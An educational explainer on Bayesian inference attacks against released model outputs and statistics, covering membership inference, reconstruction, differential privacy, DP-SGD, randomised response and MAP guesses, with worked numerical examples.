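# Bayesian inference attacks on released machine-learning outputs: the attacker's posterior, prior knowledge and the semi-honest model

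## Released models, private records and Bayes' rule

In a Bayesian inference attack, an attacker tries to infer private data from a model or statistic that an organisation has computed from the data and published. The attacker starts with some idea of what the data might be, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, to work out which possibilities the published output makes more likely. If a hospital releases a diagnostic model trained on patient files, the model may reveal some of their contents even if nobody breaks into the files themselves.

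The release is anything derived from the private data that reaches the attacker. The mechanism is the whole process, usually random, that turns the data into the release, including training and any step that protects the data. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same terms in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*. They assume that the public knows how the mechanism works and sees its output, while only the data holder sees the data.

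### Training, gradients and federated learning

A training record is one entry in the dataset used to train a model, such as a patient's file, a labelled photograph or a sentence typed on a phone. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. For each record z, a loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on that record, and training means adjusting θ until the loss is small across the dataset. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short step in the direction opposite to that average.

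A gradient depends on the records used to compute it, and sometimes it directly reveals what they contain. For example, a model might score a message by adding up one parameter for each word in it. The gradient for a word's parameter is the number of times the word occurs, multiplied by a factor that reflects the model's error on the whole message. The gradient is zero for words that do not occur, so anyone who sees it can tell which words the message contains. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) pointed out this problem in a footnote to *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that introduced federated learning.

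Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay on phones or inside separate institutions. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters to randomly selected participants, called clients. Each client computes an update from its own records and sends back only the update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records. In the simplest version, the update is the client's average gradient. McMahan and colleagues instead had each client take several training steps and return the changed parameters, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

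They also argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the model and the update, as their footnote shows.

### Releases and the usual protections

In federated learning, the updates are a release, and the server is the first to receive them. The server may be a semi-honest attacker, which follows the agreed protocol but tries to infer private data from everything it receives. Outside federated learning, an organisation may publish the finished parameters (white-box access), or it may keep them private and return only predictions in answer to queries (black-box access).

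Statistics are the oldest kind of release, and averaging or counting over many people protects individuals less than one might expect. Bell and colleagues observe that if a sector contains only two companies, publishing their average revenue lets each company work out what the other earned. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) shows that the problem also arises in large groups, using the example of a Mr X who is known to be in a medical database. One query counts the people in the database who have the sickle cell trait, and another counts those with the trait who are not named X. Both counts cover a large population, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

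Sanitising means altering a result before release so that it reveals less. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit so that no single record can dominate the sum. Noise is a random quantity the data holder adds to the result so that many different datasets could plausibly have produced it. Pruning withholds part of the result, for example by sending only some of the parameters.

Encryption, by contrast, leaves the result unchanged and hides it from anyone without the key. With homomorphic encryption, a server can add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, note that noise slows training and makes the model less useful, and that homomorphic encryption required too much computation and communication to be readily applied to networks with billions of parameters. Someone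 must also decrypt the combined result before the model can be used, and whoever does so can attack it like any other release.

### What the attacker wants to know

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive information. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

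In attribute inference the attacker already knows part of a record, say a patient's age and postcode, and tries to fill in a sensitive field such as the result of a test. Reconstruction aims at the record itself, and succeeds if the attacker recovers it exactly or within a stated error. (There is also property inference, which concerns the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with some condition. It matters less here, because it need not expose any one person.)

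Researchers often define these goals precisely as games. A challenger runs the mechanism on some data and gives the release to the attacker, who must then answer a question about the data, such as whether it included a particular record, what a missing field contained, or what the record looked like. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, built a single framework for such games and used it to formally establish how the different goals relate.

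*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) considers an attacker who has narrowed the target down to n equally likely candidates. Identifying the right one takes log₂ n bits of information, so one bit for two candidates and ten bits for 1,024. Membership inference is in effect the two-candidate case. A defence strong enough to withhold that one bit therefore also protects against reconstruction, while a defence against reconstruction alone can use less noise. Whether the weaker defence is enough depends on the setting. The paper gives the example of a social network, where everyone can see who has an account but the photos and messages need protecting.

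### Bayes' rule

Write x for a candidate, meaning one possible version of the private data, and r for the release. Before seeing r, the attacker gives each candidate a probability P(x), and these probabilities together form the prior. The likelihood P(r | x) is the probability that the mechanism would produce this release if x were the true data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the attacker's probabilities after seeing the release:

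$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(r \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over every candidate x′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. (Where the data or the release vary continuously, densities take the place of probabilities and an integral may replace the sum.)

The prior is what the attacker believes about the private records before seeing the release. The likelihood comes from the mechanism, so it matters whether the attacker knows how the mechanism works. If the mechanism is deterministic, a candidate's likelihood is one if it would have produced exactly this release and zero otherwise, and the attacker can rule out every candidate with likelihood zero. If the mechanism adds enough noise, few candidates can be ruled out entirely, and the attacker has to weigh the rest against each other.

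For weighing two candidates, it is easier to work with odds. The odds of one candidate against another are the ratio of their probabilities, so that probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 make odds of 1 to 4. Writing the rule out for x₁ and x₂ and dividing, the awkward sum cancels:

$$\frac{P(x_1 \mid r)}{P(x_2 \mid r)} = \frac{P(x_1)}{P(x_2)} \times \frac{P(r \mid x_1)}{P(r \mid x_2)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The normalizing constant in Bayes' rule cancels, which is useful because it is a sum over all possible datasets, and there are usually far too many to compute it. The odds form also puts everything the release contributes into the likelihood ratio. A data holder can't control what the attacker already knew, but can design the mechanism so that this ratio is always close to one.

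### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a limit on that factor. Take two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, which one of them lacks or, in some versions of the definition, which has a different value in each. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S]$$

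A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can alter the probability of any release by at most about 11 percent. At ε = 1, it can alter that probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. The approximate form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side. Gaussian noise needs this allowance because the probability ratio exceeds any fixed bound far out in the tails. For meaningful protection against membership inference, Hayes and colleagues want ε near 1 and δ at most one divided by the number of records.

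In practice, the guarantees are often weaker. The 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, according to NIST, which makes e^ε about 328 million. The value is this high partly because guarantees add up. If several mechanisms run on the same data, their ε values sum, and so do their δ values (Ligett, 2016, *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*). The total is an upper bound on what could leak in the worst case, and the actual leak may be far smaller, but a bound that high guarantees very little by itself. Ligett also lists the post-processing property, which helps the data holder because anything computed from a differentially private release, without going back to the data, satisfies the same guarantee.

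The definition limits the difference that one person's record can make to a release, and therefore how far the release can shift an attacker's belief about that record. It does not limit what an attacker can learn from facts that hold for people in general. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premium. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak of the smoker's data, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker in it.

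The definition so far assumes a trusted party who holds all the raw records and adds the noise at the end. As a NIST blog post points out, differential privacy doesn't help if someone hacks that party's server, because it protects only the output. The local form removes the need for trust by having each person randomise their own record before sharing it. For any two values the record could have, no reported answer may be more than e^ε times as probable under one value as under the other. OpenDP's *The Local Model* warns that results may be less accurate when every contribution carries its own noise.

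For neural networks the usual mechanism is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes as the standard technique in deep learning. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch B and computes a separate gradient for each record in it. It clips each gradient, scaling it down to length C if it is longer and leaving it unchanged otherwise. Then it sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, divides by the batch size and updates the parameters. In the notation above, with η for the step size, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the update as $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\big(\sum_{z \in B} \mathrm{clip}_C(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z)) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\big)$. Without clipping, an unusual record's gradient could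 be too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. If each record has probability q of entering a batch and training runs for T steps, ε is roughly $q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}/\sigma$, a formula that Hayes and colleagues quote while noting that tighter numerical bounds exist. This ε holds even against an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, and by post-processing it also covers the finished model.

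### Randomised response

A neural network is too large for anyone to work through Bayes' rule by hand, so the running example is a much smaller mechanism, randomized response, which is decades older than differential privacy. Warner (1965) proposed it in *Randomized Response* to get honest answers to survey questions that people would rather dodge. The respondent uses a private random device, such as a spinner, so that even the interviewer can't tell whether a given answer is true.

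In the version used here, a person answers a yes/no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. To do this, the respondent tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses a second coin and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the truth. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is no says "yes" only if both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4.

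| True answer | Probability of saying "yes" | Probability of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The private record here is a single bit, the true answer. The coins and the rule for using them are the mechanism, the spoken answer is the release, and the table lists all the likelihoods. Each column of the table shows that a spoken answer is three times as probable under one true answer as under the other, so the mechanism satisfies local differential privacy with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

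The interviewer can still estimate the share π of the population who would truthfully say yes, because the coin flips average out predictably over many people. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + π/2, so 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 people give an estimate of 30 percent. The method needs a larger sample than direct questioning. Warner calculated that when the true share is one half, it takes about 400 randomised answers to match the precision of 100 honest direct ones. Randomising can still be worthwhile if people lie when asked directly, since a larger sample does not correct for lies. Lowering the probability of a true answer from 3/4 towards 1/2 gives the respondent more protection but requires an even larger sample. At exactly 1/2, the answers contain no information about π, so no sample is large enough.

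## The attacker's posterior: what a release adds to belief

Suppose an interviewer believes, before asking anything, that a respondent's true answer is yes with probability 0.10. The respondent uses the two-coin method, which gives the true answer with probability 3/4, and says "yes". If 1,000 such people were asked, about 100 would have a true yes, and 75 of those would say "yes". The other 900 would have a true no, but 225 of them would also say "yes". Only 75 of the 300 people who say "yes" have a true yes, so the interviewer's probability rises to 0.25. A "no" would have lowered it to about 0.036, because only 25 of the 700 people who say "no" have a true yes.

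The same counting justifies Bayes' rule for whole datasets. The top of the fraction, P(r | x) P(x), corresponds to the 75 true yeses, and the sum at the bottom corresponds to all 300. That sum is the same for every candidate, so an attacker who only wants to compare candidates can drop it:

$$P(x \mid r) \propto P(r \mid x)\,P(x)$$

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the release does not depend on the data, the likelihood is the same for every candidate and the posterior equals the prior. Zhang and colleagues compare this case to semantic security in cryptography, where an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents.

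### The likelihood is the mechanism

The likelihood in effect describes the mechanism. For randomised response, it is the earlier table of four numbers. For a count with Laplace noise, it is a short formula. The noise distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and *Calibrating Data to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2012) uses a likelihood proportional to exp(−ε |Q(x) − r|), where Q(x) is the true count in dataset x and r is the released count. At ε = 0.1, a candidate dataset whose count differs from r by 10 is about 37 percent as likely to produce r as one whose count equals r.

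An attacker who assumes the wrong mechanism gets the wrong posterior. An interviewer who thought that everyone answered truthfully would jump from 0.10 to certainty on hearing "yes", and one who thought the answers were pure coin tosses would stay at 0.10. Bell and colleagues give a simpler example, with one mechanism that publishes a secret bit and another that always publishes 0. If the bit is 0, both publish 0, but the first reveals the bit and the second reveals nothing. A decision not to publish can also leak information. If a data holder withholds data only when they contain something sensitive, anyone who knows this rule can tell from the silence that they do.

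Statistical agencies often hide the details of how they protect their tables, which makes analysis harder for honest users. Karwa, Kifer and Slavković (2015), in *Private Posterior distributions from Variational approximations*, warn that ignoring the added noise can make an analysis invalid. They treat the original data as missing and include the privacy mechanism in the likelihood, much as an attacker would, but their aim is to learn about the population. In their simulations this worked better than ignoring the noise, but an analyst can only do it if the data holder publishes the mechanism.

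Secrecy may not stop an attacker anyway. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tested what happens when an attacker guesses wrongly how an image classifier was trained. Assuming a similar but incorrect network design or the wrong optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) made little difference. The attack weakened most when the attacker guessed wrongly about data augmentation (training on mirrored or shifted copies of images), but it still worked. Bell and colleagues also note that someone who works out a hidden method could learn more than the data holder intended.

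Granting the attacker this knowledge also has a mathematical justification. Suppose the data holder measures harm as an average over all the datasets that might have arisen. Then no attacker who reads the release can do more harm than one who applies Bayes' rule with the true mechanism and the data holder's own prior. A limit on the harm this attacker can do therefore also applies to less informed attackers. Jiang, Li and Tandon (2023), in *Online Context-aware Data Release with Sequence Information Privacy*, make a similar worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the mechanism, its settings and the correlations in the data. But according to Bell and colleagues, the mechanism that looks best against this ideal attacker may not be best against the attacker a data holder actually faces.

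### Repeated releases

Repeated releases are easiest to follow in odds. A prior of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9, and a "yes" multiplies the odds by 3. If the interviewer asks again and the respondent tosses fresh coins, a second "yes" multiplies them by 3 again.

| Answers heard | Odds of a true yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One "no" | 1 to 27 | 0.036 |
| One "yes" | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
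| One "yes", one "no" | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Two "yes" | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Three "yes" | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

The second "yes" adds evidence because the respondent tosses fresh coins for it. If the respondent instead tosses once and repeats the same answer every time, the second "yes" follows the first whatever the truth, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.25.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For releases r₁ to r_T that are independent once the data are fixed,

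$$\log \frac{P(x_1 \mid r_1,\dots,r_T)}{P(x_2 \mid r_1,\dots,r_T)} = \log \frac{P(x_1)}{P(x_2)} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \log \frac{P(r_k \mid x_1)}{P(r_k \mid x_2)}$$

Each "yes" adds ln 3 to the attacker's log-odds, and each "no" subtracts ln 3. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" about three times in four, so the log-odds tend to rise with repeated answers. After 15 yeses and 5 noes, the odds are 3¹⁰/9, or 6,561 to 1. By then the prior of 0.10 hardly matters, and the coin tosses no longer give much protection.

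Sometimes a later release also depends on earlier ones, as when a phone adjusts the noise on its location according to what it has already sent. The attacker then uses the probability of each release given both the data and the previous releases. Jiang and colleagues call the attacker's current posterior a belief state, and it serves as the prior for the next release. They prove that if release k can change the logarithm of any data sequence's probability by at most ε_k, all the releases together can change it by at most the sum of the ε_k. They also give a bound that can fail with a small probability δ but grows more slowly when each ε is small. For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each, the first bound is 10 and the second is about 5.85 at δ = 0.00001.

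### When the other records are unknown

Usually the attacker wants to know about one person, but the release depends on everybody. Write z for that person's record and u for all the others. To find how likely the release is for a given z, the attacker must average over everything the other records might be:

$$P(r \mid z) = \sum_{u} P(r \mid z, u)\,P(u \mid z)$$

For example, suppose a club announces that the average age of its three members is exactly 40, so their ages add up to 120. The attacker knows only that each age is a whole number from 0 to 99 and considers all ages equally likely. There is no noise, so the attacker can rule out every combination that does not add up to 120. This leaves 6,688 of the million possible combinations, and the posterior gives each the same probability.

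If one member, Anna, is 21, the other two ages must add up to 99, and 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs do. If she is 99, the others must add up to 21, and only 22 pairs do. Before the announcement, each age had a probability of 1 percent. Repeating the count for every age gives a posterior probability of about 1.5 percent for 21, the most probable age, and about 0.3 percent for 99. The announcement rules out more than 99 percent of the combinations but leaves Anna's age very uncertain. An attacker who already knew the other two ages could work out Anna's exactly.

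Bell and colleagues find something similar with five numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is uncertain. An attacker who uses only the prior to guess whether the largest number exceeds 2 is wrong 24 percent of the time. Publishing the exact median only reduces this error rate to 14 percent.

The parameters of a neural network contain far more detail than an average, but many datasets may still fit them. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied an attack on networks that sort records into two classes. When training goes well, the final parameters satisfy certain equations involving the training records, and the attacker searches for records that solve them. The true training set is one of infinitely many solutions. Others can be made by splitting a record into two and moving the halves in opposite directions, or by merging two similar records.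 If the training data do not span the whole input space, some false solutions lie arbitrarily far from the truth. In experiments on synthetic data and small photographs, reconstructions got worse as the attacker knew less beforehand about the range of the data. These results apply to attackers who rely on the equations alone. An attacker who could retrain the network on each candidate dataset might rule some of them out.

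### Correlated records

The factor P(u | z) in the averaging formula accounts for correlations between people's records. If the records are independent, knowing z doesn't change the probabilities of the others, so the factor is P(u). If they are correlated, a release about one person also changes what the attacker should believe about another.

Suppose two siblings each have a 0.10 chance of carrying some trait, but the chance rises to 0.50 for one if the other carries it. The chance must then be about 0.056 if the other does not, to keep the overall figure at 0.10. The first sibling answers "yes" by randomised response, which raises that sibling's probability to 0.25. The second sibling's probability rises to 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.056, or about 0.17, before that sibling has answered. If the second sibling also says "yes", it rises to 0.375, compared with 0.25 for a stranger who gave the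 same answer. For identical twins who always share the trait, two yeses would raise both probabilities to 0.50, as if one person had answered twice.

The same thing happens with data that one person sends over time, since someone's location at nine o'clock limits where they can be a minute later. Jiang and colleagues note that if a mechanism protects each of k strongly correlated data points separately at level ε, the leak about any one of them can be much larger than ε, with an upper bound of kε.

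### Simulating the mechanism

The club had only a million possible combinations of ages, but a realistic dataset has far too many candidates to list. If the likelihood has a formula, the attacker can explore them with a random walk. *Calibrating Data to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* uses this method for an honest purpose, to create synthetic networks that fit noisy statistics about a secret one. The walk starts from some candidate and proposes a small change, such as swapping the ends of two links. It always accepts a change that makes the candidate more probable. If a change would make the candidate a third as probable, the walk accepts it one time in three. Only ratios of probabilities matter, so the attacker never has to compute the sum in Bayes' rule. In the long run, the walk visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability.

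A trained neural network has no usable formula for the probability of its finished parameters given the training data. An attacker who saw every noisy gradient in DP-SGD could write down the probability of each step, because the noise follows a known normal distribution. But an attacker who sees only the finished parameters would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of starting point, batch sequence and intermediate parameters that could have led to them. Ordinary training involves millions of calculations that do not simplify to a manageable expression.

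Attackers can still run the training themselves. The most direct approach is to draw a candidate dataset from the prior, put it through the mechanism, and keep it if the simulated release is close to the real one. The kept candidates are roughly a sample from the posterior, like the 300 imaginary respondents who said "yes". Bell and colleagues suggest this method, approximate Bayesian computation, as a crude fallback. With millions of parameters, however, a simulated model is almost never close to the real one in every respect, so attackers compare summaries of the two models instead.

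For membership inference, the summary can be a single number. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* trains many shadow models, which imitate the released model, on random samples of similar data. Half of the training sets include the target record. The attacker computes each shadow model's loss on the target, rescales it, and fits one bell curve to the losses of models trained with the target and another to the rest. To estimate the likelihood ratio, the attacker divides the height of the first curve at the released model's rescaled loss by the height of the second at the same point. Because the other training records vary at random, the estimate averages over the records the attacker doesn't know. It also accounts for how hard the target is. A low loss on an easy photograph is weak evidence of membership, since models trained without it would do well on it too.

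Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, start from a formula for the posterior and then approximate it. Let λ be the prior probability that record z was in the training data, θ the released parameters, and φ₁ to φ_K the parameters of K shadow models. Their approximation is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{member} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{non-member} \mid \theta)} \approx \log \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta;\, z)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\ell(\phi_k;\, z)}} + \log \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

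With the usual loss for a classifier, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the released model gives the correct label 0.9 and the shadow models give it 0.6 on average, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a prior membership probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6. The exact formula would require new shadow models for every target and every guess about who else was in the training data. With 1,000 targets, 8 guesses per target and 8 models per guess, it would take 64,000 training runs, so Lassila and colleagues reuse one set of models for every target and guess.

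They also studied linked records, such as scientific papers that cite each other. Training on one record can change the model's loss on its neighbours, and the exact posterior takes this into account. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 50 percent is guessing. With 8 shadow models, using the neighbours raised the AUC from 57 to 63 percent on one citation network but lowered it from 81 to 77 percent on another. More information should not make an exact calculation worse, so the drop presumably comes from the approximations.

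Shadow models are still in use. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes a shift from training a separate classifier on shadow-model outputs towards modelling the distributions of those outputs directly. It adds that including models trained on the target record gives a stronger signal but takes more computation.

Simulation takes the most computation for language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Going from 1 to 8 shadow models improved the AUC by 13.3 percent, but going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2 percent. The AUC stayed below 70 percent for models trained in the typical way, with one pass over the data. Since adding shadow models had almost stopped helping, this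 suggests that a model's loss on one text among millions depends only weakly on whether that text was in the training data. Repetition strengthened the dependence. Training one model twice on half its dataset raised the AUC from 62 to 74 percent.

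## The maximum a posteriori guess and when it is the best guess

A posterior spreads probability over many candidates, but an attacker often wants a single answer. Zhang and colleagues define a Bayesian inference attack as a search for the candidate with the highest posterior probability, or the highest density if the data vary continuously. This candidate is the maximum a posteriori guess, or MAP guess:

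$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\log P(r \mid x) + \log P(x)\big]$$

Here "arg max" means the x that maximizes the bracketed expression. The first term, the log-likelihood, is high for candidates that would probably have produced the release. The second, the log-prior, is high for candidates that the attacker already found plausible. A candidate that fits the release perfectly can therefore score lower than one that fits slightly worse but was much more plausible beforehand. If the prior is the same for every candidate, the second term makes no difference and the attacker picks the best fit. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) sorts six published attacks by their two terms, and three use a constant prior.

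Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the candidates, and the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule drops out, as before, because it is the same for every candidate. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* that, for the same reason, the attacker can use scores that do not add up to one. A prior for photographs can be a simple penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the attacker doesn't have to add up the scores of all possible photographs.

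Zhang and colleagues also require the attack to finish in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This rules out an attacker who would have to try every possible key to an encrypted release.

In *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images* (1984), Geman and Geman used maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation to restore damaged images. Their algorithm produces a sequence of images that converges to the MAP estimate of the original. A privacy attacker faces much the same problem, where the release corresponds to the damaged image and the mechanism corresponds to the process that damaged it.

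### Matching the guess to the aim

Whether the MAP guess is best depends on the attacker's goal. Decision theory represents this goal with a loss, a number for how bad each guess would be given the truth. The best guess has the lowest average loss under the posterior.

In the club example from the previous section, the attacker knows only that the three members' ages add up to 120. The posterior for Anna's age rises gently to a peak at 21 and then falls slowly until age 99.

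Suppose first that the loss is 0 if the attacker guesses the exact age and 1 otherwise. The average loss of a guess g is then 1 − P(g | r), and the attacker minimises it by choosing the most probable candidate. This is the MAP guess, 21. It is right only 1.5 percent of the time, but no other age is right more often. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) also models an attacker on federated learning who gets one guess at the secret and no credit for a close one.

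If large errors are worse than small ones, the loss might be the square of the error. Its average splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(x-g)^2 \mid r\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x \mid r) + \big(E[x \mid r] - g\big)^2$$

The first part is the variance of the posterior, which the attacker can't change. The second is zero when g is the posterior mean, so the mean is the best guess. Anna's posterior mean is 40, because the ages average 40 and the attacker can't tell the members apart. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, is about 26 years for a guess of 40 and about 32 years for a guess of 21. Measuring error by distance instead of squared distance makes the median the best guess, as *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) notes in its list of common losses.

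| Aim | Best guess | For Anna's age |
|---|---|---|
| Name the exact value | Mode | 21 |
| Smallest average squared error | Mean | 40 |
| Smallest average distance | Median | 36 |
| Come within 5 years | Centre of the most probable 11-year span | 21 |

The last aim is often the realistic one. A reconstructed photograph with one pixel slightly off is as much of a privacy breach as a perfect copy. Balunović and colleagues therefore count a guess as a success if it lies within a distance δ of the truth. Write B(g, δ) for the ball around g, meaning all the candidates within that distance. The average loss is the probability that the truth lies outside the ball:

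$$1 - \int_{B(g,\delta)} p(x \mid r)\,dx$$

The best guess is the centre of the ball that contains the most posterior probability. Finding it requires integrating the posterior over the ball, which for an image has thousands of dimensions. This can't be done exactly in practice, so Balunović and colleagues average the log-likelihood plus log-prior over a few random points in the ball. They show that several earlier attacks on gradients in effect check only the centre, and so make the MAP guess.

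They also state that the best guess approaches the posterior mode as δ shrinks to zero. Textbooks often say this too, but Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, proved that it can fail. Their counterexample has a very sharp spike at zero, where the density reaches its maximum of 1. Further out are infinitely many flat-topped bumps, each narrower and slightly taller than the one before, but all lower than 1. However small the ball, it captures more probability at some bump than at the spike. An interval of width 0.25, for instance, captures about 0.167 at the spike and at least 0.176 at the second bump. The best guess therefore does not approach the mode. Bassett and Deride give a condition on the shape of the density that rules out such cases, and the claim holds for an ordinary bell curve.

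### A salary behind an average

Suppose a company publishes the mean of ten salaries, in thousands, after adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. An informed attacker, who knows every record except the target, adds up the other nine salaries and gets 450. If the published mean is 52, the attacker multiplies it by ten to get 520, then subtracts 450 to estimate the tenth salary at 70. Multiplying by ten also scales the noise, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 5.

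Before the release, the attacker's prior for this salary was a normal curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Leaving out constants, the score to maximise is

$$-\frac{(s-70)^2}{2 \times 5^2} - \frac{(s-50)^2}{2 \times 10^2}$$

The first term pulls the guess towards 70 and the second towards 50. The estimate has half the standard deviation of the prior, so it gets four times the weight, and the maximum is at (4 × 70 + 50)/5 = 66. The posterior is another normal curve, centred on 66, with a variance of 1/(1/25 + 1/100) = 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5.

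A normal curve is symmetric and has one peak, so the mode, mean, median and centre of the most probable interval are all 66, and the attacker's aim does not change the best guess. With the release, the chance of guessing the salary to within 5 rises from 38 to 74 percent.

The same noise protects each salary much more in a larger group. If the company published the mean of 1,000 salaries with the same noise, an attacker who knew 999 of them would have to multiply the published mean by 1,000 to estimate the last one. That estimate would have a standard deviation of 500, so the posterior would be almost the same as the prior.

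### Misleading peaks

Other posteriors have several peaks, and then the aims can conflict sharply. *FIRM* (2026), a paper on image reconstruction, includes a small test with points in four equally likely clusters at the corners of a square. A measurement shows that a point's first coordinate is near 1.5, but its second is equally likely to be near 1.5 or −1.5. The posterior mean of the second coordinate is 0, where there are practically no points. A MAP guess picks one of the two clusters and is wrong about half the time, but it is at least a value that could be true. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for choosing a peak for the same reason.

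However, the highest peak may not contain the most probability. Suppose that after a release, the attacker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an employee earns a standard starting salary of around 40, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The other 80 percent forms a broad peak around 66 with a standard deviation of 4.5. The narrow peak is more than twice as high, so the MAP guess is 40. But a guess of 40 is within 5 of the true salary only 20 percent of the time, while a guess of 66 is that close about 59 percent of the time.

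### Changing the coordinates

The MAP guess for a continuous quantity also depends on the scale the attacker uses. Suppose the posterior for the natural logarithm of someone's savings is a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on the logarithm of 20,000 dollars. On the logarithmic scale, the MAP guess corresponds to 20,000 dollars. If the attacker converts the posterior into dollars before finding the peak, the guess is about 7,400 dollars, even though the attacker's beliefs are the same.

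The guess moves because density is probability per unit, and changing the scale changes the units. One unit on the logarithmic scale covers a much wider range of dollars at the top than at the bottom. Converting to dollars therefore lowers the density more at the top, which shifts the peak down. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) shows the same effect when someone replaces a quantity by its cube or its reciprocal.

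The posterior mean, like the maximum a posteriori guess, depends on the choice of coordinates, as *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) points out. In the savings example, the mean is about 33,000 when calculated in dollars and 20,000 when calculated on the logarithmic scale and converted back. The median is 20,000 either way, but it has no obvious equivalent for a record with many numbers. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) proposes measuring density against a fixed geometric notion of volume, which gives the same peak in all coordinates, but the choice of geometry still has to be justified.

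For a privacy analysis, it is more natural to specify how close a guess must be to count as a success. Coming within 5,000 dollars and coming within 10 percent are different aims, so they can reasonably have different best guesses. The choice of scale does not matter when the secret is one of a list of candidates, because relabelling the candidates leaves their probabilities unchanged. It also matters little when the posterior is narrow. In the salary example, searching for the peak on a logarithmic scale moves the guess only from 66 to about 66.3.

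### Records with many parts

A photograph or a page of text contains thousands of numbers or words, and the most probable version of such a record can look nothing like a typical one. If a biased coin with a 60 percent chance of heads is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 10²²². A typical sequence has about 600 heads. Each sequence with 600 heads is far less probable than the one with 1,000, but there are vastly more of them.

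Something similar happens with continuous data. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on models that generate video, gives the example of a vector of D independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when all the numbers are zero, but almost every sample lies about √D from that point. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the distance is about 55.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They built a sampler that steers towards images with a high density under the model. The results were blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a small-image dataset, none of the 512 ordinary samples they compared at each of several noise levels had a higher density than these images. Blurring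 real photographs of faces also always raised their density, and more blur raised it further.

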